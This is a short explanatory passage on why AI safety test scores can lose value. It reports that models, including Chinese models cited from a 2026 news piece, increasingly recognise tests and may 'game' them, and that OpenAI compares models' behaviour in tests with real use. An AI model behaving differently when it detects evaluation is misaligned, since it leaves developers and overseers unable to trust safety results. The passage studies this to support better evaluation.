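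The same score can also become weaker evidence over time. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. If a developer's new model passes a test that its old one failed, the new model may be safer or may just be better at recognising tests. More tests of the same kind won't show which explanation is right if the model can recognise them all.

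OpenAI has begun to track how its models' behaviour differs between tests and real use. This could work well for common faults, such as ignoring a warning, because ordinary use provides plenty of cases to compare. It will be much less useful for attempts to cause a catastrophe, because developers hope never to see one in real use.
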